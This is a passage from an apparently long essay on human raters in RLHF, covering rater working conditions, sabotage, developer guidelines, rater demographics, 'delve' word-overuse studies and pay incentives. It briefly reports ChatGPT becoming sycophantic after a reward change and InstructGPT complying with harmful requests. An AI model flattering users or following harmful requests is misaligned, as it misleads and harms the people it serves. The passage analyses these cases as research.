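Even if finished models behaved as predicted, other causes could explain it. The second prediction contrasts the hypothesis with training that makes a model equally warm on every subject. But a company that deliberately trained its chatbot to comfort people in distress would also get a model that was warmest with them. The paper lists intentional design among the alternatives and says that the audit alone cannot rule it out. The direction of the effect is also uncertain, because an exhausted rater might be impatient with long, emotional answers and prefer a short,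 detached one. Vendors' records or a controlled experiment could show which kind of answer strained raters prefer, and this should be established before anyone tries to find their influence in a finished chatbot.

### Sabotage

A rater can also do bad work on purpose. In *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, a September report for the news site 404 Media, Joseph Cox (2026) quotes an anonymous contractor who had worked on models for various AI companies. The contractor described trying to sabotage the training, either by choosing at random without paying attention or by deliberately picking the worst answer.

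If the account is true, at least one person could do this and keep getting work for some time, but it doesn't show how common sabotage is. It is also weak evidence that bad conditions cause sabotage, because the contractor spoke of feeling guilty about the work at the start, and the published remarks don't mention low pay or short deadlines. Marx's chapter includes an older example of a link between pace and withheld effort. He quotes a trade unionist who thought that employers' complaints about workers holding back their skill had much to do with a trick in London engineering shops, where masters paid one fast man extra to set the pace for the rest.

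The contractor doubted that it made much difference, since hundreds of other people were rating results too. Arithmetic supports this for a lone saboteur. Suppose raters normally choose the better of two answers 75% of the time. If 1% of them choose at random instead, the figure falls to 74.75%. If that 1% can tell the answers apart as well as everyone else but always report the opposite, it falls to 74.5%. In both cases, the better answer would still get most of the votes. Saboteurs would matter more if they were numerous, if they coordinated, or if a developer had only one person rate each comparison, as OpenAI mostly did for InstructGPT. Deliberate reversals should also be easier to catch than random choices, because a rater who reverses every answer will fail nearly every gold task (a test item with a known answer) that they don't recognize as a test.

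### Flexibility and skill

Many raters like the work, or at least its hours. Respondents to the American survey described earlier valued flexibility and working from home, and Alamo's employees were proud to have desk jobs. Marx conceded that piece wages tend to develop workers' "sense of liberty, independence, and self-control", though he thought they also made workers compete with each other. *Discipline and Label* (2024) argues, however, that the exchange between annotators and technology firms only looks voluntary, since the workers have to meet their basic needs.

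The quality of the ratings depends on whether raters can disagree without risking income they need. A retired teacher who rates answers for extra money may value the job's flexibility and ignore the pressure, while a parent who can only work from home may value the flexibility even more and be terrified of losing the job. Job satisfaction is therefore a poor measure of how freely a rater judges. If the labor argument is right, raters with other income should depart from the expected answer more often, which a vendor could check.

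If working conditions do distort ratings, the damage is likely to be greatest where two answers are close in quality or the better one is hard to recognize without checking. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that when one answer is clearly better, ratings probably reflect stable preferences. Many professionals, such as emergency doctors and newspaper editors, judge well under pressure, but they rely on training and on learning how their earlier decisions turned out. Some chatbot comparisons are far easier than the decisions these professionals make, but others require specialist knowledge. Jackson-Artis had less than a week of training, and one of her tasks was to enter details of chemotherapy options for bladder cancer, a subject she did not know.

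### The moral claim and the data claim

It would be wrong to withhold wages or to expose people to disturbing material without support even if the resulting data were perfect. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk write that their concern about data quality adds to the ethical case for better conditions and does not replace it. The ethical case would therefore still hold if experiments found that underpaid raters judge as well as anyone else.

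Miceli and Posada link working conditions to data quality when they try to persuade clients to improve those conditions. The clients they interviewed agreed that outsourcing companies like Alamo cost more than platforms but delivered better data, which they attributed to stable teams and direct communication. Yet Miceli and Posada also found that at such companies, "data quality" means producing exactly what the client expects. By that standard, better conditions could improve the data by making workers more reliable at supplying the client's judgment, without making them any freer to disagree with it.

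## The view that developers' instructions set the values

If good data means data that matches the developer's judgment, raters' circumstances may matter less than their instructions. On this view, developers decide what a model learns because they write the guidelines, choose the gold tasks that check whether raters follow them, remove raters who deviate and decide how to use the ratings.

Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI described their own work partly in these terms, writing that they had aligned InstructGPT to the contractors' preferences but also to "our preferences, as the researchers designing this study". The researchers wrote the guidelines and answered questions about difficult cases in a shared chat room. They also chose contractors partly by how often their flags of sensitive text and rankings of answers matched the researchers' own, with a flexible cutoff of 75% agreement on each,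 so someone who ranked answers by a very different standard would probably not have been hired.

Some critics of the industry also describe developers as being in control. Miceli and Posada met workers who used their clients' definition of hate speech even when they disagreed with it. The union CWA quotes a GlobalLogic evaluator who said, "I am treated like a robot".

The two sides disagree about who should answer for the results. If raters only apply rules, a developer can ask the public to judge it by those rules and leave pay and hours to the vendor. A labor critic can reply that a company with this much control over the work should answer for both raters' conditions and the chatbot's values. Judging a developer by its rules is also difficult when many of them are confidential. OpenAI published the goals and trade-offs that guide its models in its *Model Spec* (2025), but outsiders usually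 see its raters' guides only when someone leaks them.

### Three roles for a rater

Coyne argues that developers rarely say what raters' judgments are for. He distinguishes three possible roles, which he calls extension, evidence and authority. The question about physically disciplining a pet, where one answer is a refusal and the other is a list of punishments, can illustrate all three.

In the extension view, raters apply the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time to consider. The rater tries to work out which answer the company would choose. If the company wants a refusal and the rater picks a different answer, the rater has made a mistake, and the designers have no reason to let that choice stand.

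When designers treat a rater's judgment as evidence, it gives them a reason to believe something. The judgment may concern a fact, such as whether hitting a dog makes it more aggressive, and then a veterinarian's opinion is worth more than most people's. It may also concern public opinion, such as whether most people would find the list offensive, and then a dog owner who sees nothing wrong with a smack also provides useful information.

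When raters have authority, their judgments count because of who they are. A random, representative group of people acts as what Coyne calls a "mini-legislature" and decides whether the chatbot should answer such questions. The designers then have a reason to follow the group's decision even if they think it is wrong.

Coyne shows that each role calls for a different way of running the work. The questions below apply his suggestions to the pet example.

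| Role | Who should rate | What to ask | How to check | How to combine votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People who judge as the designers would | Which answer best fits company policy? | Gold tasks, agreement rates | Pick one winner |
| Evidence about facts | People with relevant expertise | Given what you know, is this advice harmful? | Agreement rates | Usually pick one winner |
| Evidence about public opinion | A representative sample, or people who understand public opinion well | Would most people find this offensive? | Avoid gold tasks and agreement rates | Keep the share of votes |
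| Authority | A random, representative group | Should the system be able to give this answer? | Avoid gold tasks and agreement rates | Use a rule that is fair to the people affected |

Suppose 60 of 100 raters choose the refusal. If their job is to apply the company's judgment, the other 40 have probably misunderstood that judgment, and the developer can record a win for the refusal. A majority can also be a good guide to facts if raters judge independently and are right more often than not. For example, if each of 11 veterinarians is right 70% of the time, a majority of them will be right about 92% of the time. But if the developer wants to know public opinion, recording only the winner discards the size of the majority, which is what it wanted to learn. If the raters have the authority to decide, majority rule is the usual starting point, but it may be unfair to a group that loses every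 vote.

Coyne classifies InstructGPT as mainly extension. He puts Anthropic's 2022 work under evidence, because the company mostly let raters interpret "helpful" and "harmless" "as they see fit". Anthropic's decision to do this is a counterexample to the strong form of the view that instructions set the values, although the company still chose the raters and the two words.

### What goes wrong when the roles are mixed

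Extension and authority cannot be combined, because a company that selects people for agreeing with its staff cannot also claim that they speak for the public. Extension and evidence usually conflict too, because matching the designers' opinions is a different goal from finding the truth. The exception is when the designers want the model to follow the facts or the community's views. Evidence and authority are easier to combine. For example, people accept a jury's verdict partly because they expect it to be right and partly because of how the jurors were chosen.

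Coyne describes three resulting problems. One, which he calls self-defeat, is that one part of the process undermines another. For example, Anthropic let its raters interpret the criteria freely but also kept a Slack channel for discussing hard cases, which made their judgments less independent. Coyne accepts that the channel may have been necessary to get the work done.

Fragmentation happens when unclear instructions leave raters to pick their own role. In its InstructGPT guidelines, OpenAI asked contractors to ensure that answers were "helpful, truthful, and harmless". On the pet question, one contractor could have tried to guess OpenAI's policy, another could have relied on knowledge of animals, and a third could have followed their conscience. The reward model would have learned from all three as if they had answered the same question. Coyne suggests that fragmentation may partly explain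 why raters often disagree.

Coyne considers misattribution the most serious problem. It occurs when a developer publicly describes raters as experts or representatives but keeps control of their judgments. Blame for a harmful answer then appears to shift partly to the raters, although the developer still has most of the responsibility. Coyne calls this "responsibility laundering".

People whom a company can dismiss seem unlikely to have authority over it. Coyne replies that an organization can create roles with the power to bind it, as governments do when they set up independent agencies. That is possible in principle, but the GlobalLogic worker who had to reach 97% accuracy did not have that kind of independence.

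Coyne recommends different procedures for different questions. The company can decide whether its chatbot sounds excited or neutral, but it should consult experts about drug doses and measure community standards to decide what is offensive. On political controversies, it should seek binding input from a representative public.

### How OpenAI changed its instructions

When collecting training data for InstructGPT, OpenAI told contractors to put helpfulness above truthfulness and harmlessness. For the final evaluations, it put truthfulness and harmlessness first because these were "what we really care about". The researchers postponed the difficult design decisions involved in training a model to refuse harmful requests.

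Under the training instructions, a contractor had good reason to rank the list of punishments above the refusal, because the list answered the question. Under the evaluation instructions, the refusal would usually have ranked higher. Those instructions allowed an exception if the other answer was much more helpful, only slightly less truthful or harmless, and not about a high-stakes subject such as medicine or law. A contractor whose opinions and pay had not changed could therefore rank the two answers in opposite orders at different stages of the project.

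InstructGPT behaved much as the training instructions would suggest. Ouyang and colleagues thought its greatest limitation was perhaps that it usually did what users asked, even when this could cause harm. When a prompt explicitly asked for toxic text, its output was much more toxic than GPT-3's. But InstructGPT had also learned to follow instructions by imitating contractors' example answers. OpenAI did not train a second model with the priorities reversed, so nobody can tell how much of this behavior came from the order of priorities.

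A developer can also change a model's behavior by changing how much each kind of feedback counts. In 2025, OpenAI added a reward signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of its answers. Georgetown Law's *AI Sycophancy & OpenAI* quotes the company's explanation that its changes weakened the main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". OpenAI made this decision, and no rater had to change their mind. But the company had not set out to teach excessive flattery, so controlling how the ratings were used did not give it full control over the result.

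*Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) describes leaked guides and other internal material from a project in which OpenAI pays hundreds of contractors to review real ChatGPT conversations. The documents show contractors training ChatGPT to be less sycophantic and to stop presenting itself as human. For each task, they read the user's request, summarize what they think the user wants, and then rate and critique a set of answers. One guide describes the desired style as "clear, natural and appropriately warm".

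According to a summary of Cox's report by the Chinese news site 凤凰网, the rules allow ChatGPT to say that it found some information but not that it knows how something feels. It also can't say what it likes "as a chef". A rater who finds "I know how that feels" comforting is supposed to mark it down anyway, which is extension in Coyne's sense. If strained raters prefer unconditional validation, as Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suspect, such a rule might counteract that preference.

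One of the reviewers nevertheless described the guides as frequently changing and self-contradictory. The work paid more than $50 an hour, so good pay does not guarantee consistent instructions. Even the rules that 凤凰网 describes leave room for judgment, because raters must decide how warm an answer can be without implying that the chatbot has feelings. The leaked material is good evidence of what OpenAI wanted, but it does not measure how much the ratings changed ChatGPT.

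### Political instructions at xAI

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, gave raters openly political instructions. Business Insider's *Inside Grok's war on woke* draws on internal documents and conversations with seven current and former employees. It reports that a training document told "tutors", as xAI calls its raters, to look out for "woke ideology" and "cancel culture" in the answers of its chatbot, Grok. One sample prompt asked whether it is possible to be racist against white people.

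Snoswell, in *How do you stop an AI model from turning Nazi?*, gives more details from the same investigation but does not independently confirm them. The onboarding documents stated that Grok should not impose an opinion that confirms or denies a user's bias, and that it should not claim both sides of a debate have merit when they do not. A tutor judging an answer about racism against white people has to decide which rule applies, which depends on whether the tutor thinks both sides have merit. Raters may therefore have to use their own politics to carry out a company's political aims, even when the company states them this plainly.

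Grok's answers did change, but the best-known test of this measured the effect of its system prompt, the text that a developer puts before every conversation. The New York Times asked Grok 41 political questions from NORC, a research organization at the University of Chicago. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers to the political right* explains that reporters recreated earlier versions of the chatbot with xAI's past system prompts. xAI can rewrite the system prompt without collecting any new ratings.

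According to FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025), xAI's updates had moved Grok's answers to the right on more than half of the questions by July 11, 2025, especially those about government and the economy. Answers to about a third of the questions, mostly on social issues such as abortion, had moved to the left. The test shows that a developer can influence a model's politics, though not always in the direction the developer wants. It does not show whether the tutors had any effect, because the reporters compared system prompts, not ratings.

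If the tutors' ratings did influence Grok, Coyne's argument suggests that xAI used the wrong procedure. He would have a representative public decide political questions, while xAI asked its tutors to apply the company's own view. But this objection concerns the legitimacy of the instructions, and even illegitimate instructions could shape a model's values.

### What Google denies

In late 2024, Google also changed its raters' instructions to encourage them to rate answers that were partly outside their expertise. This could favor good writing over accuracy on technical subjects, but only if the ratings influence the model.

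Google has played down its raters' influence on its models. Tangermann, in *It Turns Out That Google's AI Is Being Trained by an Army*, quotes the company's response to a Guardian investigation of the raters. Google called them "quality raters" whose feedback helps it measure how well its systems work, and said their ratings "do not directly impact our algorithms or models".

As with Google's earlier statement about Bard, the word "directly" does not rule out influence through a reward model. But the reference to measurement suggests that raters may only test finished versions. If Google uses the ratings only for that, no model learns from them.

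Testing can still influence which model the public gets. At the imitation stage of InstructGPT, OpenAI trained several versions and used reward model scores to choose the final one. Those scores reflected contractors' rankings, although OpenAI had not trained any of the versions on the rankings. If Google releases whichever version its raters like best, their preferences similarly affect which model the public gets.

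However, selecting a version this way conveys much less information than training does. Choosing one of eight versions conveys at most as much information as three yes-or-no answers, while OpenAI's reward model learned from hundreds of thousands of comparisons. Raters could tip the choice toward a warmer or more cautious version, but they could hardly teach the model a specific way of answering questions about pets. If Google uses the ratings only for tests, both its instructions and its raters' working conditions probably affect Gemini's values less than critics fear.

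Raters can't settle the matter, because many do not know what happens to their work. Laura Edelson, a computer scientist quoted in NYU Tandon's *Google’s AI chatbot is trained by humans who say they’re overworked, underpaid, and frustrated*, called labeled data part of the "secret sauce" of Bard and ChatGPT. Her comment supports the importance of such work in general, but she does not say how Google used these ratings. Google could resolve this by stating whether it trains any reward model on them.

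### Where raters have to fill the gaps

Guidelines cannot cover every case, and OpenAI's evaluation instructions for InstructGPT left some decisions to the contractors' own preferences. OpenAI told them to settle borderline cases by asking which answer they would rather receive from a customer assistant trying to help them, and to use their "best judgment" on the hardest trade-offs.

OpenAI also found some of its criteria too vague to use. Early in the project it asked contractors whether an answer was "potentially harmful", but dropped the question because they had to speculate too much about how someone might use the answer. It asked narrower questions instead, such as whether the text denigrated a protected group or contained violent content. Specific questions leave less to interpret, which is also an attraction of the written constitutions that some developers use with AI feedback. However,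 specific questions can miss harms that nobody thought to list.

Raters may not notice that they are filling gaps in the instructions. All 19 contractors who answered OpenAI's satisfaction survey said the instructions made clear what they were supposed to do, yet contractors whose ratings trained the model disagreed on more than a quarter of comparisons. The researchers may not have shared a single standard themselves. In an earlier project on summarizing text, researchers agreed with one another only about 73% of the time.

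Most of these gaps probably had little to do with morality. Of the 33,000 prompts used to train InstructGPT's reward model, only about 360 (1.1%) asked for a moral judgment, and 7.7% asked for opinionated content. But because there were so few moral prompts, and usually a single contractor ranked the answers to each, the model may have learned a good deal about moral questions from a few people's interpretations.

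The choice of raters can change the result even if the guidelines stay the same. Ghafouri and colleagues found that removing highly inconsistent raters from RLHF data reversed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. This counts against the idea that instructions alone determine the ratings, but it supports the broader claim that developers are in control, because developers decide whom to remove.

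### Bias that starts in the instructions

Instructions can also have effects that their writers never intended. In *Don't Blame the Annotator*, Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022) examined 14 datasets that researchers use to test how well language models understand text. Paid workers wrote the questions in these datasets after reading instructions that included a few examples. On average across the datasets, about 73% of the examples in the instructions shared a simple pattern of words, and the same pattern appeared in about 61% of the workers' questions.

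In one dataset, about 36% of the examples shown to workers began with "What is the name", as did about 59% of the questions the workers wrote. For that dataset and one other, Parmar and colleagues also compared questions written with and without examples. The pattern was much less common without them, which is good evidence that the examples helped cause it.

When Parmar and colleagues trained models only on questions that followed the pattern, the smaller models scored about 25% lower on questions without it than on questions with it, and the larger ones about 8% lower. The dataset creators had wanted to test reading comprehension in general, but their examples narrowed what workers wrote and what some models learned.

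These workers wrote questions rather than comparing answers, so their work most resembles the stage of RLHF where contractors write example answers for the model to imitate. Something similar could happen with preference ratings. If every good answer in a guide happens to be long, raters may come to reward length, even though the guide never mentions it. The developer's instructions would then shape the model without expressing the developer's values.

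It is unclear how often this happens with preference ratings. Ouyang and colleagues called for more research on how different instructions affect raters and models, and four years later Coyne was still asking how much they affect raters' judgments. One experiment has tested clear rules alongside higher pay. To isolate the effect of instructions on a model's values, researchers could give similar groups of raters different guidelines for rating the same answers, then train a separate model on each group's ratings.

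## The view that raters' backgrounds decide whose values are learned

Guidelines leave some decisions to raters, who may decide differently depending on their age, politics or country. Gonzalo, the Venezuelan data worker who labeled hate speech, thought Latinos would define it differently than his clients did. Some researchers conclude that a company partly chooses a model's values when it chooses the raters, even if nobody hires with that in mind.

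### A few people supply much of the feedback

In *The Past, Present and Better Future of Feedback Learning*, Kirk, Bean and colleagues (2023) reviewed 50 papers on training language models with human feedback. Most relied on fewer than 100 people. In Anthropic's 2022 RLHF work, 20 people supplied 80% of the feedback, and in a 2021 project by Nakano and colleagues, five people supplied half. Kirk and colleagues cite Perez and colleagues (2022) as evidence that such narrow pools have introduced political and religious biases into models.

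A pool of raters is effectively smaller when some supply more of the ratings than others. Statisticians calculate its effective size by squaring each person's share of the ratings, adding the squares and dividing 1 by the total. If five people supply 10% each, their squares alone add up to 0.05, so the pool is equivalent to at most 20 equally active raters, however many others took part. If 20 people supply 4% each, it is equivalent to at most about 31. Samples this small often misrepresent a divided public. If the public is evenly split on a question, about a quarter of random samples of 20 people will show a majority of 13 to 7 or larger.

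One person's taste can matter too. If a rater supplies 5% of the comparisons and always picks the more formal answer, while everyone else is evenly split, formal answers win 52.5% of the time. Training can turn even this small lead into a strong tendency toward formal answers.

This is a risk rather than a certainty, because giving extra weight to five people changes nothing if they prefer the same answers as everyone else. Outsiders can rarely check whether they do. Kirk and colleagues found solid documentation of the raters in only nine of the 50 papers.

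### Who trained InstructGPT

InstructGPT is one of the nine. Ouyang and colleagues sent their contractors a voluntary, anonymous survey, and 19 of about 40 replied. The nationality percentages imply that 18 people answered that question: four Filipinos, four Bangladeshis, three Americans, and one person each from Albania, Brazil, Canada, Colombia, India, Uruguay and Zimbabwe. About three-quarters of respondents were under 35, and none were 65 or older. Almost nine in ten had a university degree.

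Kirk and colleagues describe the typical rater in their review as an American aged 25 to 34 with a master's degree. Respondents to OpenAI's survey of its contractors were similarly young and educated, but most were not American. Rater groups can therefore be unrepresentative in different ways from one project to the next. OpenAI's survey leaves out half of the contractors and doesn't show how many rankings each respondent supplied.

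OpenAI could not legally hire contractors by demographic group, so it asked candidates for which topics or cultural groups they felt comfortable identifying sensitive speech, and considered the answers in hiring. This may have widened the team's knowledge, but it relied on candidates' confidence in their own judgment.

The rest of the screening probably reduced the influence of background, because it favored people who ranked answers the way OpenAI's researchers did. A Bangladeshi graduate who passed the screening may judge chatbots more like a researcher in San Francisco than like most people in Bangladesh. The reward model successfully predicted the choices of raters it had not trained on, which fits this explanation. But for that test, OpenAI divided raters into groups with similar amounts of data, not by nationality, so it could have missed differences between nationalities.

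### Training the same model on different groups

The most direct way to test the argument is to train copies of one model on different people's ratings. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) did this in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, with ratings from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Each participant rated five answers to prompts about gender, using five-point scales for toxicity, emotional awareness and three other qualities. A model without safety filters wrote the answers, so that participants would see some objectionable ones.

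People who rated the same answer gave different scores about 85% of the time. Earlier researchers built DICES, a 2023 dataset of safety ratings, on the idea that such disagreement is useful information and not just error. Some of the disagreement in Ali and colleagues' data followed demographic lines. Men rated the answers as 18% less toxic than women did, and Black participants rated them as 44% more emotionally aware than white participants did. The differences are probably smaller than these percentages suggest, because they come from a type of regression that usually models the odds of a higher rating. For example, if a woman has a 50% chance of calling an answer toxic, a man whose odds are 18% lower has about a 45% chance.

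Ali and colleagues then trained seven language models on equal numbers of ratings from contrasting groups. They also varied how they collected and combined the ratings. The table gives the average differences between the resulting models, where 0.05 equals five percentage points.

| First model compared with second | Quality measured | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Liberal raters vs. conservative raters | Emotional awareness | 0.049 higher |
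| White raters vs. Black raters | Emotional awareness | 0.046 higher |
| Female raters vs. male raters | Toxicity | 0.035 lower |
| Five-point scale vs. two choices | Toxicity | 0.044 lower |
| Every rating kept vs. majority vote | Toxicity | 0.084 lower |

The raters' backgrounds therefore affected the finished models, but only modestly. The developer's choice between keeping every rating and taking a majority vote mattered more than twice as much as the raters' gender. Averaging the ratings worked almost as well as keeping them all, even though it left one label per answer, as majority voting did, so having fewer labels to train on doesn't explain majority voting's poor result. Using only the answers on which all raters agreed did worst, reducing toxicity by 0.039, compared with 0.242 when the researchers kept every rating. A developer that discards disagreement may therefore lose much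 of the benefit of having a varied group of raters.

Black and conservative participants rated emotional awareness more generously, yet models trained on their ratings scored lower on it. One possible reason is that training changes an answer less when raters already approve of it. The scores came from GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model that agreed with human experts 85% of the time. A lower score means that GPT-4o-mini rated the answers as less emotionally aware, and the participants whose ratings were used in training might disagree.

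Group averages also predict individual opinions poorly. Ali and colleagues measured agreement on toxicity within each group using Krippendorff's alpha, which has the same scale as kappa. It ranged from 0.33 among conservatives to 0.44 among Black participants, and it was 0.38 for both men and women. Two women may disagree about an answer even though women as a group find such answers more toxic than men do. A company that wants to learn the average opinion of women, or of Filipinos, needs many raters from that group.

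### A more representative panel

*Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (Sana, Wu and Wells, 2026) reports a test of whether a model changes when its raters resemble the public. The researchers used PRISM, a public dataset from 2024 of people's scores for chatbot answers and details of their backgrounds. They drew a panel of 145 by lottery from the dataset's 1,394 usable raters, much as organizers do for a citizens' assembly. They used quotas to make the panel roughly match American adults on seven characteristics, including age, religion and education.

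One copy of a Llama model learned from everyone's ratings and another from the panel's. A third also learned from everyone's ratings, but with more weight on raters whom the lottery was more likely to pick. The test used 75 principles for AI behavior that about 1,000 Americans had helped write and vote on in an earlier project. GPT-5.2 wrote 40 questions for each principle and ranked the models' answers. The model trained on the panel's ratings ranked above the one trained on everyone's 61.8% of the time.

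Demographics probably explain only a small part of this result. Sana and colleagues proved that their weighted training has the same objective as training on a panel, averaged over all the panels the lottery might draw. If representativeness had caused most of the improvement, the weighted model should have done nearly as well as the panel model, but the weighted model beat the model trained on everyone only 52.0% of the time.

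The panel model may also have benefited from repetition. It was trained on about 5,700 comparisons instead of 57,750, so the same amount of training repeated each one about ten times as often. A shorter training run left the models in the same order and narrowed the gaps only modestly, which suggests that repetition was not the main cause either. Chance may also partly explain the result, because the researchers trained on only one panel, and a different 145 people could have produced a better or worse model.

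The panel was representative of Americans in some respects, but only 56 of its 145 members took part from the United States. A British rater can match an American in age, education and religion and still have different views on guns or health care. A truly representative panel might still be worth having for the sake of legitimacy, as Coyne argues for cases where raters have the authority to decide.

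### What raters' backgrounds cannot explain

A language model also learns opinions and stereotypes from the text it is trained on before anyone rates its answers. Ouyang and colleagues tested InstructGPT on Winogender and CrowS-Pairs, two sets of sentences that measure gender bias and other social stereotypes, and it did not do significantly better than the original GPT-3. Feedback from its raters, who came from at least ten countries, did little to change these associations. Raters have the least influence on subjects their comparisons rarely cover, and few of InstructGPT's prompts raised moral questions.

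Even deliberate attempts to make a model reflect a particular population can fail. *Population Fidelity* (2026) scores how well models represent the populations of different countries. Tuning models toward German culture improved this score in 42.5% of 1,440 comparisons across demographic groups and lowered it in 49.7%. Within Germany, the tuning helped in only 18 of 48 comparisons. Tuning toward Mexican culture did about as badly. These experiments tested cultural tuning in general, so they are weaker evidence about preference ratings in particular, but they give reason not to assume that a model will represent whichever group it learns from.

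Some preferences may also be so common that the mix of raters hardly matters. In *PRISM-X* (2026), models trained on people's preferences wrote longer answers, by an average of 71 characters in the first reply and 297 over a whole conversation. People tended to rate longer answers higher. If most groups share this preference, a representative panel will teach a model to write longer answers, as an unrepresentative one would.

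### The case of "delve"

Words are easier to count than values, so several researchers have looked for traces of raters' dialects in chatbots' writing. After ChatGPT appeared, words such as "delve" and "intricate" became much more common in scientific abstracts. In 2024 the journalist Alex Hern suggested that ChatGPT had learned "delve" from workers in Africa, which the programmer Simon Willison called "a pretty solid theory". Elezea's *How cheap outsourced labour in Africa is shaping AI English* (2024) quotes Hern's argument that the word is much more common in Nigerian business English than in British or American English, and that AI companies send this work to places where English speakers are cheap to hire.

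Juzek and Ward (2024), in *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, found little support for this view. They identified 21 words that ChatGPT overused and that had suddenly become more common in medical abstracts. They found no variety of English in which these words were especially common, but most of their samples from different countries had only about a million words, which is small for studying rare words. Chooi (2026), in *Stylistic Transfer from Annotator Communities to Large Language Models*, found "delve" about four times as often in Nigerian text as in American text, but the Nigerian figure is based on only five word pairs.

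Juzek and Ward also asked 201 people in India to choose between abstracts with and without the overused words. The participants showed no significant preference overall. But when "delve" appeared in the first sentence, they tended to choose the other abstract, perhaps because they associated the word with AI.

Juzek and Ward (2025) returned to the question with a larger experiment in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*. They first compared two versions of a Llama model, one from before and one from after the later stages of training, which included direct preference optimization. When both continued the same medical abstracts, the earlier version used "nuanced" about 0.6 times per million words and the later one about 51 times.

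Juzek and Ward then built 30 pairs of abstracts of similar length, in which one abstract contained many more of the words that had become common after training. They left out "delve" and other notorious words. The 400 participants came from the Global South, 90% of them from Africa. Juzek and Ward excluded careless and very fast responses. In the rest, participants chose the version with more of the newly common words 52.4% of the time. That is almost the same lead as in the example of the rater who always picks the formal answer, so it could change a model's vocabulary considerably.

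Juzek and Ward report that the preference is highly significant, but the statistical evidence is weaker than that suggests. Their main test treats all 4,039 ratings as independent, although each participant gave about 19 of them. A second analysis, which allows for differences between participants and between pairs of abstracts, also estimates the preference at 52.4%, but its reported significance comes from comparing that estimate with 0% instead of 50%. With the same margin of error, 52.4% is not significantly different from an even split (p is about 0.13).

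Even if the preference is real, the experiment cannot show that it comes from African English, because nobody from Britain or North America judged the same abstracts. Juzek and Ward point out that age could explain it. Raters tend to be young, and almost all the overused words were already becoming more popular before ChatGPT. The task could also be the cause, since people skimming an unfamiliar text may treat an impressive word as a sign of quality.

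Chooi tried to isolate the influence of Nigerian raters by comparing Llama models released before and after March 2024, when Scale AI closed its Remotasks platform to workers in Nigeria. Meta released Llama 2 in July 2023 and Llama 3.1 in July 2024. If Nigerians helped train Llama 2 but not Llama 3.1, only Llama 2's answers should reflect their style. Chooi compared how often pairs of neighboring words appeared in the models' answers and in samples of Nigerian and American English, using a distance that runs from 0 for identical patterns to 1 for completely different ones.

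Before the later training, both models were closer to the Nigerian sample than to the American one by 0.015. Training changed this gap very little, increasing it by about 0.003 for Llama 2 and reducing it by about 0.002 for Llama 3.1. Llama 2 did not become more like the Nigerian sample. Its distance from that sample rose from 0.691 to 0.695, and the gap grew because its distance from the American sample rose more.

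Llama 2 avoided contractions such as "it's", which fits the formal style of much Nigerian writing. But Llama 3.1 used "delve" more often than Llama 2, even though Nigerians had lost access to the platform by then, which counts against Hern's theory. Chooi considers the counts too small to settle the question. It is also an assumption that Nigerians worked on Llama 2 at all, based on Scale AI's prominence in the industry and Meta's later purchase of 49% of the company.

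The experiments make it plausible that human feedback encouraged chatbots to use certain words. They do not show that African English was the reason.

### Who takes the work and who stays

Working conditions and backgrounds are hard to separate because pay and recruitment help determine who the raters are. A project that pays $16 an hour attracts different people from one that offers lawyers $400. Managers at Alamo, the Argentine outsourcing company, preferred applicants who could not find work elsewhere. A vendor's business decisions can also change the pool of raters even if the guidelines stay the same, as when Scale AI closed Remotasks to workers in Nigeria, Kenya and Pakistan.

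Working conditions also affect how much influence each rater has. Suppose one person works ten hours a week for extra money and spends six minutes on each comparison. Another depends on the income, works 40 hours and spends three minutes on each. The first submits 100 comparisons a week and the second submits 800. If the developer counts every comparison equally, the second person has eight times as much influence on the model, despite spending half as long on each one. Paying by the task encourages this kind of difference, which could help explain how a handful of people supply half of a dataset.

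This makes it harder to compare groups in commercial data. If a vendor's Kenyan raters prefer formal answers more than its American raters do, the cause may be the English they speak, or it may be that they earn less per task and have to skim. Ali and colleagues reduced this problem by recruiting everyone through the same platform for the same task. Juzek and Ward paid their participants about $15 an hour and note that researchers cannot ethically recreate the stress and low pay that many raters report. Their experiments can therefore miss preferences that appear only when a rater is in a hurry.

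Developers can keep prolific raters from dominating by giving each person equal weight, as Sana and colleagues did with their panel. Weighting helps much less with groups that barely appear in the pool. PRISM had 1,394 usable raters from several countries, but the largest panel that could match American adults within the quotas had 145 people.

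## Do pay and time limits change the ratings?

Pay and deadlines help determine who becomes a rater, and they may also change how carefully the same person works. In a hypothetical example, a vendor pays $5 for each task that passes review. A rater who works carefully spends 15 minutes on each task, and 98% of the work passes, so the rater earns an average of $19.60 an hour. If the same rater hurries and spends six minutes on each task, only 80% passes, but the rater finishes ten tasks an hour and earns an average of $40.

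Paying more per task strengthens the incentive to hurry. Raising pay from $5 to $10 a task doubles the advantage of hurrying, since careful work then earns $39.20 an hour and hurried work earns $80. At $5 a task, fines could reverse the incentive, but the vendor would have to charge more than $10.62 for each failed task, over twice what the task pays. A weekly bonus for passing at least 95% of tasks would have to exceed $816 for a 40-hour week, even if careful raters always got it and hurried raters never did.

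Raters paid $20 an hour earn nothing extra by hurrying. But the vendor gets four tasks an hour from a careful rater and ten from a hurried one, so it has a reason to limit the paid time per task. If it pays for at most six minutes a task, the careful rater earns $8 an hour. Even without such a cap, vendors that pay by the hour may impose productivity quotas, as call centers do, according to *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021).

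The threat of dismissal can make careful work the better choice. Suppose the vendor still pays $5 a task but dismisses raters when they fail for the tenth time. The hurried rater fails twice an hour and lasts about five hours, earning $200. The careful one lasts about 125 hours and earns $2,450. The threat only works if raters have enough future work to lose. If the project ends after ten hours, the careful rater has earned $196, while the hurried one earned $200 in the first five.

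All of this assumes that review catches most bad work. If reviewers only compare each choice with an approved answer, a rater who picks at random will match it half the time. At one minute a task, that rater earns $150 an hour until someone notices the guessing.

### Experiments on pay

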